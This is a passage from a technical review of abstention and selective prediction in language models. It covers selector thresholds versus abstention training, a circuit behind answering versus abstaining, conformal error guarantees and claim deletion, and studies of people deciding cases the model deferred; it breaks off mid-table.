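An operator can move a selector's threshold at any time, whereas a model trained to abstain has one fixed coverage, so the two designs are hard to compare. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first makes fewer errors and the second gives more correct answers, but the second might also reach 99% accuracy on the 5% of questions where it is most confident.

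### Where the gain from abstention training comes from

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, solved this problem by adjusting the selector's threshold until the selector answered as many questions as the abstention-trained model. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of short factual questions: Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA.

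At equal coverage c, an abstention method can lower the risk only by improving the answers or by choosing better which ones to withhold. With r₀ as the original model's error rate when it answers everything, the risk is

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis.

G_ans is the number of original errors that training corrected, minus the correct answers it spoiled, as a share of the questions answered. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. The results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on TriviaQA translate into these counts per 1,000 questions:

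| | TruthRL | Selector with semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of the original model | 398 | 398 |
| Questions withheld | 273 | 273 |
| Original errors among them | 235 | 237 |
| Net errors corrected by training | 45 | 0 |
| Errors left among 727 answers | 118 | 161 |
| Selective risk | 16.2% | 22.1% |

TruthRL and semantic entropy were almost equally good at choosing which questions to decline. TruthRL made fewer errors because its training had improved the answers. Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, the original model would have wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined. The figure was 84.6% for semantic entropy, 74.8% for P(True) and 59.5% for log-probabilities. Comparing TruthRL with log-probabilities alone would therefore have made abstention training look much better at choosing when to abstain than it is. Feng and colleagues had found the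 same pattern in image classifiers.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the models only to answer correctly, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. They added a selector after training. The table gives the average selective risk in percent, measured at the abstention-trained model's coverage in each row. UCPO is another reinforcement-learning method, and TruthRL uses its usual reward of 0 for abstaining.

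| Abstention training method | Its own risk | Original model with semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 23.6 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL | 26.9 | 31.3 | 26.0 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 24.6 | 22.6 |

Even a selector on the untrained model did better than R-Tuning and UCPO. The comparison with TruthRL was closer. Across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, the accuracy-trained model with a probe had a risk 1.5 points lower on average and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The whole lead came from Qwen3-8B, the one reasoning model (a model trained to write out its reasoning before answering), where the risk was 5 points lower. On the other two models, TruthRL's risk was 0.3 points lower. The experiments show that a separate selector can match good abstention training, but give little evidence that it is better.

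The accuracy training gave no credit for abstaining, a scoring method that Kalai and colleagues criticize. This did little harm here because a selector checked the answers afterwards, but the training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, most clearly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Refitting a probe after training largely avoided this loss, though it requires answers labelled right or wrong. Semantic entropy needs no labels, but in these experiments it required generating ten extra answers per question.

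The selector has a clear advantage over TruthRL for choosing a coverage. When TruthRL's reward for abstaining was −1, the same as for an error, the trained models answered nearly everything. At −0.9, coverage fell abruptly, and higher rewards changed it little and not always in the expected direction. In eight of the nine combinations, raising the reward from −0.5 to +0.5 changed coverage by less than 5 percentage points. Adding a selector after a TruthRL model can lower its coverage but not raise it, because the model has written no answers to the questions it declined.

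### A learned selector and its limits

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested both designs on a somewhat larger model, Qwen3-14B. They rescaled the penalty rule so that, at threshold τ, a correct answer earns 1 − τ, an error −τ and an abstention 0. The score is then positive only if the fraction of given answers that are correct exceeds τ.

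The selector is a small add-on to the original model that predicts whether an answer is right. It was trained on 8,000 answers, four from the original model to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, and calibrated on 500 other questions. The baseline filtered answers by the original model's P(True) score and was calibrated on the same 500 questions. Both were tested on the same answers to 2,000 new questions.

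Averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9%, while selective risk fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. The two thresholds look quite different:

| Threshold | Filter: coverage | Filter: risk | Selector: coverage | Selector: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 40.2% | 23.0% | about 41% | 16.2% |
| 0.85 | 0.1% | 0% | 20.9% | 11.3% |

At 0.65, the selector answered about as often as the baseline filter and made fewer errors. Almost all of its gain in coverage comes from the 0.85 setting, where the filter released only two answers, both correct.

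Terven and colleagues also refit the old P(True) score on the same 8,000 labels, and this changed nothing, so the extra labels alone do not explain the improvement. The selector had learned to rank answers better. It scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one 85.2% of the time, compared with 77.9% for the original score.

Terven and colleagues also tried to train the model itself, using four versions of reinforcement learning with three random seeds each, but the results were inconclusive. The best version answered 27.6% of questions with a risk of 22.1%, and the differences between versions changed direction from seed to seed. Training may have been difficult partly because the penalty cancels out when every response to a question is an answer. The method compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the others, so subtracting the same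 τ from each score has no effect. The model therefore learns nothing about abstaining until at least one of its responses is an abstention. TruthRL succeeded with different data and settings, so this result doesn't rule out reinforcement learning in general.

Simply telling the original model the threshold produced the worst result, an average score of −0.14. The model answered 79.4% of the questions and got 42.9% of those wrong. Stating the penalty in the question lets evaluators measure whether a model takes it into account, but it does not replace training or a selector.

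The selector also failed to get a positive score on other data. Terven and colleagues applied it without changes to 500 questions from NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. At a threshold of 0.65, the score turns negative if more than 35% of the answers are wrong, and 45.7% were. At 0.85 the limit is 15%, and 33.8% were wrong. Never answering would have scored higher in both cases. The selector still ranked these answers much better than the original score did. Its probabilities were too high for the new questions, so recalibrating it on a few hundred of them might have helped.

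Errors in automatic grading account for some of the failure. The program counted an answer as correct only if it matched a reference answer after minor clean-up, and a review of 150 responses found that it had marked 40 correct answers wrong. Fixing those cases barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA. On NQ-Open, it raised the average score to −0.004, which is too close to zero to tell whether answering was better or worse than always abstaining.

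### Questions without an answer

People also ask questions that nobody could answer as worded. For example, nobody can work out the dose for a dog prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions across 20 datasets. They include questions with no known answer, questions that rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion, and questions about events after the model's training. Others lack necessary details or leave the user's intention unclear.

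The main measure was how often a model abstained when it should have. Pointing out a false premise or asking for the missing detail also counted as abstaining. A small language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels in 88% of the cases checked, so small differences between models are unreliable.

Abstention scores ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions about well-known unknowns to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing information. Model size made almost no difference, with the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 abstaining about as well as the 8-billion-parameter version. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

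The finding about reasoning training is more likely to last, because it comes from comparing reasoning models with the ordinary models from which developers made them. Kirichenko and colleagues tested two such pairs and found that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, its main subjects. When the researchers removed the given facts from a mathematics problem, the reasoning models often invented them and gave a definite answer, sometimes after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. Letting the models reason for longer raised accuracy on ordinary problems but generally lowered abstention further.

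Reasoning training probably reduces abstention because it rewards correct final answers to problems that all have one. The Tülu 3 series fits this explanation. Its developers released a copy of the model after each training stage, and the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers reduced abstention. A carefully written instruction made models abstain more often, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it improves how the models reason about uncertainty.

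### The commit–abstain circuit

A model could answer an unanswerable question because it fails to detect that the question is unanswerable, or because it detects this and answers anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved but fail to act on that information. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) traces this failure to particular parts of the model.

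Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, which move information between words, and an MLP, which processes each word's representation. Every part adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines a score for each possible next word. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score of any word that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among 17 words that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" or "Unclear". If this margin is positive, the model leans towards answering. The margin can be calculated before the model writes anything, and its sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

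The experiments covered ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three datasets in which half the questions were answerable. A random answerable question had a higher margin than a random unanswerable one 81% of the time, so the models carried information about which questions they could answer. But the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

The total is a sum, so the margin splits into a contribution from each part. To find the parts that matter, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each promising one and tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the tuning twice, once while pushing all gates to close and once while pushing them to open. They labelled parts commitment-promoting if their gates stayed open under the closing pressure, and abstention-promoting if their gates stayed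 closed under the opening pressure. Most parts followed the pressure and dropped out, which left a median of 5.2% of each model.

The commitment-promoting parts tend to lie in earlier layers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the tendency to answer builds up first, and that a correction towards abstaining comes late and is often too weak. However, the labels don't establish which way a part pushes, because the method classifies a part by whether it raises the margin more on answerable or on unanswerable questions. A part that always pushes towards answering can still count as abstention-promoting if it pushes harder on the unanswerable ones. The evidence for what the parts do therefore comes mainly from switching them off and strengthening them.

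Switching off the abstention-promoting parts changed 17.1% of decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% the other way, but hardly affected how well the margin separated the two kinds of question. Switching off the commitment-promoting parts also produced more answers, despite their name, and made the separation much worse. Switching off the same number of random parts did less damage. The commitment-promoting parts seem to carry most of the information about whether a question can be answered.

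Strengthening the parts moved decisions in the expected direction without making them better:

| | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model unchanged | 29.6% | 32.0% | 69.2% |
| Abstention-promoting parts strengthened | 19.7% | 41.5% | 69.4% |
| Commitment-promoting parts strengthened | 41.8% | 21.0% | 68.6% |
| Separate classifier reading the circuit | about 24.5% | 12.7% | 81.4% |

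The strengthened models gave up about as many good answers as they avoided bad ones, so the share of correct decisions stayed the same. Moving a threshold has the same effect. Even multiplying the output of the abstention-promoting parts by 1,000 did not stop the models from answering unanswerable questions.

The improvement came from a small separate classifier that uses the contributions of the circuit's parts to decide, before the model answers, whether to abstain. Most of the gain came from fewer needless refusals. The same kind of classifier based on random parts of the model reached only 69.4%, so the circuit contains useful information. However, locating the circuit adds less than that comparison suggests, because HaMI, an existing detector that uses the model's full activations, reached about 79% on the same questions. On two datasets not used in training, the share of correct decisions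 was 6.9 percentage points higher with the circuit classifier than with the model's own margin.

Semantic entropy, which worked well for Zhang and colleagues, made the right decision only 55% of the time here, barely better than chance. It detects answers that vary between attempts, so it can miss an unfounded answer that a model gives every time. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the circuit on wrong answers to answerable questions. An operator who has to catch both kinds of answer may need two different signals.

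### What abstention costs

Users may object that a model that often says "I don't know" is less useful. The experiment by Kalai and colleagues shows how much they lose with a simple filter. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice, compares the two answers, and abstains if they are inconsistent. Their published scores, with no penalty stated in the question, imply roughly these results per 100 questions:

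| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 99% → 70% |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 93% → 56% |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 96% → 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 67% → 54% |

The filter reduced coverage by 13 to 45 percentage points, but between two thirds and four fifths of the answers it removed were wrong. For Gemini 3 Pro, it removed 19 errors and 10 correct answers, so it is worth using if an error does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. For the other models, this threshold is even lower. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would still rank all four models lower with the filter than without it.

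Stricter thresholds withhold more correct answers. In the tests by Terven and colleagues, Qwen3-14B with the threshold stated in its instructions gave about 45 correct and 34 wrong answers per 100 TriviaQA questions. With the selector, it averaged 26 correct and fewer than 5 wrong. A user who can easily check an answer might prefer the model without the selector, but one who would act on the answer without checking it probably would not.

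Low coverage can also reflect how little a model knows. With TruthRL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered only 20% of PopQA questions, but the original model would have got about 92% of the withheld questions wrong. The loss is more genuine when models decline answerable questions, as Nguyen and colleagues' models did for 32% of them. With their classifier, the models declined only 13% and also answered fewer unanswerable questions, so better selection can recover some coverage without adding errors.

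Someone still has to choose the confidence threshold for answering, and users rarely state one. Kalai and colleagues note that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. A selector lets an operator set different thresholds for different uses, but a general-purpose assistant has to infer from the question how much harm an error would do. A benchmark that states the penalty for errors does not test this ability.

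## Removing answers and claims to meet a guaranteed error rate

An operator may need to promise that at most 5% of the answers a system gives are wrong. A threshold that produced 5% errors on the calibration set does not guarantee this, because a set of limited size can contain unusually few errors by luck. The usual solution is to calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate and require that bound to stay below the target.

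### From counted errors to an upper bound

The operator runs the model on the calibration set, gives each answer an uncertainty score, and marks each answer right or wrong. For each candidate threshold, the operator counts the answers the system would accept and how many of them are wrong.

If the system accepts 300 answers and all are correct, the 95% upper bound on the error rate among accepted answers is about 1%. If the true error rate were r, the chance of seeing no errors would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%, and lower for any higher r.

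With k errors among n accepted answers, the bound b is the solution of

Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ,

where the sum runs from j = 0 to k, C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of n, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is too low. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound. For 6 errors in 300 answers, an observed rate of 2%, the 95% bound is about 3.9%. The threshold would pass with a target of 5% but fail with a target of 3%.

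Hoeffding's bound, k/n + √(ln(1/δ)/2n), is easier to calculate but much looser. It gives 7.1% for 300 answers with no errors, so no result on 300 answers could meet a 5% target.

Several thresholds may pass. The operator takes the loosest of them, because it lets the system answer the most questions.

### Why trying many thresholds needs a correction

A 95% bound is too low in up to 5% of calibration sets. If an operator tries 100 thresholds, the chance that at least one bound is too low can be much higher. Choosing the loosest threshold that passes makes this worse, because an unsafe threshold can pass if the calibration set happens to contain few of the errors it would let through.

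The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 100 thresholds and δ = 0.05, each bound can have at most a 0.0005 probability of being too low. For 300 answers without an error, this raises the upper bound on the error rate from 1% to 2.5%.

*Learn then Test* (2021) describes a less conservative alternative called fixed-sequence testing. The operator orders the thresholds in advance, for example from strict to loose, tests each in turn at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can approve an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

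Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, brought such guarantees to deep networks. Their algorithm finds the threshold by binary search, which takes about log₂ m steps for m calibration examples, and divides δ by the number of steps. For 5,000 examples that means 13 bounds instead of thousands. They used δ = 0.001 and got these results on CIFAR-10:

| Target error rate | Error rate on test images | Coverage |
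|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, the algorithm guaranteed a 2% error rate at almost 60% coverage. An answer counted as correct there if the right class was among the network's five best guesses.

### The same guarantee for language models

*COIN* (2025) applied confidence bounds of this kind to question answering. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) proposes a similar method called CIC. Dong and Shinnou tested it on seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions from TriviaQA and the multiple-choice dataset CommonsenseQA. Their uncertainty score was semantic entropy over ten sampled answers. They randomly split each dataset into calibration and test halves 100 times. The table shows some of the results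 with the Clopper–Pearson bound, averaged over the splits in which CIC found a threshold.

| Model and questions | Error, answering all | Error, 5% target | Coverage, 5% target | Error, 10% target | Coverage, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, CommonsenseQA | 16.8% | 4.4% | 66.1% | 9.2% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 27.1% | 4.1% | 39.1% | 9.0% | 60.8% |
| Vicuna-13B, CommonsenseQA | 34.7% | 5.5% | 4.1% | 7.1% | 13.2% |
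| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 11.5% | 4.2% | 71.6% | 9.0% | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, TriviaQA | 16.3% | 3.8% | 23.8% | 8.6% | 51.7% |

The error rate usually ended up just under the target, while coverage depended heavily on the model. At looser targets of 15% to 25%, many of the models could answer everything. With a 5% target on TriviaQA, Hoeffding's bound yielded no threshold for six of the seven models in any of the 100 splits.

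Vicuna-13B missed the 5% error target on CommonsenseQA. CIC found a threshold in only 14 of the 100 splits, and the average test error in those was 5.5%. The theorem behind CIC allows this because a calibration that returns no threshold counts as a success. When few calibrations pass, a large share of the passes are due to luck, so an operator should be wary of a threshold that only just passed after many failed attempts.

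The theorem also requires dividing δ by the number of thresholds, which the experiments did not do. Dong and Shinnou justify the undivided δ by appealing to fixed-sequence testing, but their published algorithm checks every calibration score and keeps the loosest one that passes, even if earlier ones failed. The results are therefore evidence that the method works on these datasets, but the proven guarantee does not apply to them.

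Any such guarantee also depends on how the operator marks answers as right or wrong. Dong and Shinnou counted a TriviaQA answer as correct if its wording was similar enough to the reference answer, and Qwen2.5-7B got 12.5% wrong. Zhang and colleagues had measured an error rate of about 40% for the same model on TriviaQA. Different prompts or questions may explain part of the gap, but similarity scoring can also count a wrong name as correct because it resembles the right one.

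### Controlling the average error instead

A bound that holds for 95% of calibration sets forces the system to withhold many answers. The method Linear Expectation Constraints (LEC) lets the system answer more questions by controlling only the average error rate over all possible calibration sets. With a target error rate of α, each wrong answer the system gives adds 1 − α to a total, and each correct answer it gives subtracts α. At a 10% target, for example, nine correct answers offset one error. If the expected total is zero or less, the error rate is at most α.

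*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out that the standard theorem for such averages does not apply, because it requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold loosens, whereas here each correct answer lowers the total and each error raises it. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) constructed an exact counterexample in which LEC's rule of taking the loosest threshold that passes on the calibration data exceeds the target error rate.

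One correction starts from a strict threshold shown to be safe by some margin on separate data. It then loosens the threshold by a limited number of calibration cases, few enough that the margin covers the worst effect the extra answers could have. On three question sets, this gave higher coverage than the starting threshold, but a small margin left little room to loosen it.

### Deleting claims from an answer

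*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a method that deletes only the doubtful claims from an answer, so a biography with one doubtful date can keep the rest of its content. The method uses conformal prediction, which bases its guarantee on how a new case ranks among the calibration cases. The target is the share of filtered answers that contain no false claims.

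A language model first splits the answer into separate claims, and each claim gets a confidence score. The best of the scores they tested came from sampling five more answers to the same question and counting how many contain the claim. Suppose a short biography gives these results:

| Claim | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| She was a journalist | 5 | Yes |
| She worked for a national newspaper | 4 | Yes |
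| She won a national prize | 3 | No |
| She wrote two books | 2 | Yes |
| She was born in May | 1 | No |

To remove all the false claims, the filter has to delete every claim with a score of 3 or less, including the true one about her books. The safe threshold for an answer therefore depends only on its highest-scoring false claim.

The operator finds this safe threshold for every calibration answer and sorts the thresholds. With 99 calibration answers and a 10% error target, the filter uses the 90th smallest. The safe threshold of a new answer from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is therefore a 90% probability that it is no higher than the threshold in use, in which case the filter removes all the answer's false claims. With n calibration answers and an error target of α, the filter uses the threshold ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded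 up, counting from the smallest. A 1% target needs at least 99 calibration answers.

The proof holds for any confidence score, even a random one, but a poor score makes the filter delete more true claims. The proof assumes that the language model joining the remaining claims into a text does not add or change any.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three datasets, and checked the claims by hand. On FActScore, which asks for biographies, only about a quarter of the original answers were free of false claims. The filter raised this to about 80% by removing around half of the claims. On Natural Questions, it raised the share of answers without false claims by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, it achieved a similar gain by removing only about 10% of the claims.

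In one example, GPT-4 listed four people called John Estes. The filtered answer kept only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes, with his profession and years of birth and death.

### How much content survives

Later experiments found much larger losses of claims. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on medical questions (MedLFQA) and biographies (WikiBio). The table shows the percentage of claims each method kept.

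| Data and target | Original 2024 method | Threshold adapted to the question | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 80% of answers free of false claims | 6 | 56 | 71 |
| Medical, 95% | 1 | 18 | 30 |
| Biographies, 80% | 2 | 19 | 43 |
| Biographies, 95% | 1 | 6 | 13 |

The original method kept 2% of the claims in these biographies, compared with about half in the paper that introduced it. The difference may be partly due to the small sample in the original experiment. The method is also sensitive to confident errors. If 10 of the 99 calibration answers contain a false claim with the highest possible score, the threshold for a 90% target must be above that score, and the filter deletes every claim.

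Noh and colleagues' method, MACI, depends less on a single bad claim. It sorts the claims by their estimated probability of being true and multiplies these probabilities until the product falls below a calibrated threshold. Claims with probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.9 and 0.8 give products of 0.98, 0.95, 0.86 and 0.68, so a threshold of 0.8 keeps the first three. MACI also sets separate thresholds for different groups of questions and combines ratings from three large language models. Better ratings may explain much of its lead, since the method in the middle column used agreement between sampled answers instead.

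*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) introduced that middle method. It also proposed a way to keep most claims by lowering the guaranteed probability for difficult questions, so the user sees a different probability with each answer. When Noh and colleagues set this second method to keep about as many biography claims as MACI did at a 90% target, only 72% of its answers were free of false claims.

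The filter can also meet its target by deleting whole answers, because an empty answer contains no false claim. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports an example in which GPT-4o-mini answered questions that require combining several documents. At a 95% target, 97.2% of the filtered answers counted as fully supported by the evidence, but only 10.8% contained any claims. Of the answers that did, 78.5% were fully supported. About one in five of the answers with any text therefore contained an unsupported claim, while a user might expect one in twenty from the target.

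Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, propose reporting the share of non-empty answers and the error rate among them. They also measure whether the remaining text contains enough correct information to answer the question. At high factuality targets, it often did not. Larger language models did not reliably score claims better, and a small model trained to check whether a document supports a claim matched or beat them. The researchers estimate that this small model used less than a hundredth of the computation.

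### Vaguer claims instead of deleted ones

A filter can often make a doubtful claim safer by making it less specific. A model that is unsure whether someone was born on 30 July 1942 may still be right that she was born in the 1940s. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) replaces uncertain claims with more general ones and uses a calibration set to choose the confidence level below which it replaces them. Over 500 runs per dataset, the average error stayed close to the target. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) found a similar trade-off between accuracy and detail on short factual questions, and showed that developers can train a model to adjust its wording this way itself.

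Deletion causes a different problem in reasoning, where later steps depend on earlier ones. If a filter removes the second line of a calculation, the third may be true but no longer follow from the lines that remain. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be correct and to form a coherent argument.

Some systems ask a language model to repair the gaps left by removed claims, but *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) warns that this can introduce new false claims. It proposes generating complete answers from a region where the model is confident, instead of filtering them afterwards.

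### An average over cases

All these guarantees describe an average over cases like those in the calibration set. Suppose a system answers 900 easy questions with a 2% error rate and 100 hard ones with a 32% error rate. It makes 18 + 32 = 50 errors in 1,000 answers, which meets a 5% target, but about a third of its answers are wrong for a user who asks only hard questions. If half of the answers were to hard questions, the overall error rate would be 17%.

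In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues measured such differences for claim deletion. They used one threshold for eight topics, aiming for 80% of answers to be free of false claims. For Gemma-3 12B, the actual share ranged from 65% for artworks to 88% for films. They then trained a small network to predict from the prompt's wording how to scale the threshold, which narrowed the range to 78–81%.

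This removed claims on topics where the filter had been too lenient and restored them where it had been too strict, so the total hardly changed. Both versions still deleted about 81% of the correct claims. With Mistral 7B, they deleted about 82% and left fewer than four claims per answer.

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested a single threshold for removing whole answers to multiple-choice science questions, with a 10% error target. When they changed the mix of easy and hard questions after calibration, the error rate exceeded the target in up to 47% of trials. They defined difficulty by the model's own uncertainty, but the failure persisted when they used another model's scores instead.

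Their alternative calibrates a threshold for each difficulty level and one overall. With the original mix of questions, it met the target in every trial for two of the three models, but coverage fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen3-4B and from 70% to 48% for Llama-3.1-8B. The error rate among the remaining answers was about 2%, far below the permitted 10%, so the method withheld many answers that the target would have allowed.

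Smaller groups give a more precise guarantee but leave fewer calibration cases for each threshold. No method can guarantee an error rate for each individual question without assumptions about the data.

### When new cases differ

The ranking argument fails if new answers come from a different source than the calibration answers. Chen and colleagues calibrated a filter on claims written by GPT-4 and then applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B. The share of answers free of false claims often fell below the target, most clearly in mathematics. Some scoring methods stayed above the target, but only by deleting many more true claims, and they fell below it for other models.

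They also replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, and the share of answers without a false claim dropped sharply. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration set brought that share back to the target. But because the scores did not separate the invented claims from the true ones, the filter became stricter and left many more answers empty.

Changing only a model's settings can make a guaranteed error rate less reliable. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) kept the questions the same and varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's wording is, and the quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save memory. Across eight small models and four datasets, tests with unchanged settings substantially overstated how reliable the guarantees were after such a change. Operators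 who compress a model should therefore calibrate it again.

If only the mix of questions has changed, reweighting the calibration set can help. Noh and colleagues calibrated MACI mostly on easy medical questions and tested it mostly on hard ones. They aimed for 80% of answers to be free of false claims, but only 65–77% were, depending on the group of questions. They then resampled the calibration set to resemble the new questions, which raised the range to 75–84%. This requires a sample of the new questions but no labels for their answers. It would not correct for a change of model, because the labels would still be for the old model's answers.

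## People deciding with a system that withholds its answer

A threshold or a guaranteed error rate controls the errors among the answers a system gives. The withheld cases usually go to a person, who also makes mistakes, so selective risk alone does not show whether abstention helps. For medical diagnosis, Konuk and colleagues (2024) therefore want to evaluate the model and the doctor as one system.

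### The error rate of the combined system

If the model's answers take effect without review and a person decides the remaining cases, then

total error = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × human error on the deferred cases.

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, coverage was 80% and selective risk was 3.75%. If the person gets 20% of the 200 deferred cases wrong, the total error rate is 0.8 × 3.75% + 0.2 × 20% = 7%, compared with 10% for the model alone.

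The model would have got 70 of the 200 deferred cases wrong, or 35%. Deferral therefore lowers the total error only if the person's error rate on those cases is below 35%. At 35% the total error is 10%, the same as without deferral, and at 40% it is 11%.

The formula should use the person's error rate on the deferred cases rather than their average error rate, because deferred cases tend to be hard for people too. Suppose the same person would get only 2% of the other 800 cases wrong. Their average error rate is then 5.6%, and using it in the formula would give a total of 4.1% instead of 7%. This person would make fewer errors than the combined system by deciding all 1,000 cases alone, but would have five times as many cases to decide. The combined system is more accurate than the person alone only if the model's selective risk is lower than the person's error rate on the cases the model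 answers.

Chow's rule gives the best threshold if c, the loss from abstaining, equals the human error rate. If a person gets 20% of the deferred images wrong at every threshold, the best coverage in the CIFAR-10 example is again about 85%.

These calculations treat human error as a fixed number, but in experiments it changes with what people are told and which cases they receive.

### Telling people that the model deferred

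Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested different messages to people judging whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. About seven in ten did not. An ensemble scored each photograph for the presence of an animal, and the system deferred to a person when the score fell within a chosen middle range.

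The researchers set that range to defer about 1% of pictures. The ensemble was right on 97.8% of the pictures it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred. They estimate that people would need about 3 hours a month to review the deferred pictures, compared with 302 hours for all 109,000. The 302 hours allows ten seconds for every picture, although they estimate that easy ones take one second. With easy pictures at one second each, the full set would take about 33 hours, so deferral would still save about nine tenths of the work.

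The 198 participants, recruited online, first practised on ten examples with the model's help. Each then judged 80 pictures on which the model had deferred, 20 under each of four conditions: they saw the model's guess, a note that it had deferred, both, or neither. They did not know that the model had deferred on all 80. The researchers had chosen the pictures so that the model's guess was right on half of them. The table shows the participants' accuracy, and its two figures for a visible guess are derived from the published averages.

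| | Guess hidden | Guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| Not told of the deferral | 58.4% | about 56.6% |
| Told of the deferral | 61.9% | about 58.9% |

People made better decisions when they were told that the system had deferred, and worse ones when they were shown its guess. Bondi and colleagues believe that people concentrated harder once they knew a picture was difficult, but they did not measure how long people took to decide.

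The study has better evidence for why the guess did harm. Without any message, participants agreed with the model on 69.6% of the pictures it got right and 44.9% of those it got wrong, so a smaller share of answers could change to match a correct guess than a wrong one. Showing the guess alone raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points where the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points where it was wrong. People also followed the guess more often when they were unsure themselves.

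The better message has little effect on total error because the system deferred so few pictures. A gain of 3.5 points on 1% of cases lowers total error by 0.035 points, while the same gain on 20% of cases would lower it by 0.7 points. Bondi and colleagues do not expect the pattern to hold for every dataset or level of expertise. Two wildlife experts who took the same survey also did better when told that the system had deferred, but the other effects differed slightly.

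### Hiding wrong predictions from clinicians

Simulations of abstention often assume that people react to a withheld prediction as if there were no model. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) made this assumption when they simulated emergency care in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*. When the model was better than the clinicians, hiding its doubtful predictions gave better results than the clinicians achieved alone. However, the simulated clinicians followed fixed rules, so the study cannot show how real clinicians respond to a missing prediction.

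*On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read the records of patients with acute respiratory failure, judged whether each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause, and chose treatments. Each clinician handled three patients without AI and then six with it.

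In the six AI cases, 125 clinicians saw every prediction. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the predictions that the researchers had picked out as mostly wrong. The table covers only the diagnoses for which the second group saw this message, on which the model was right 10% of the time.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
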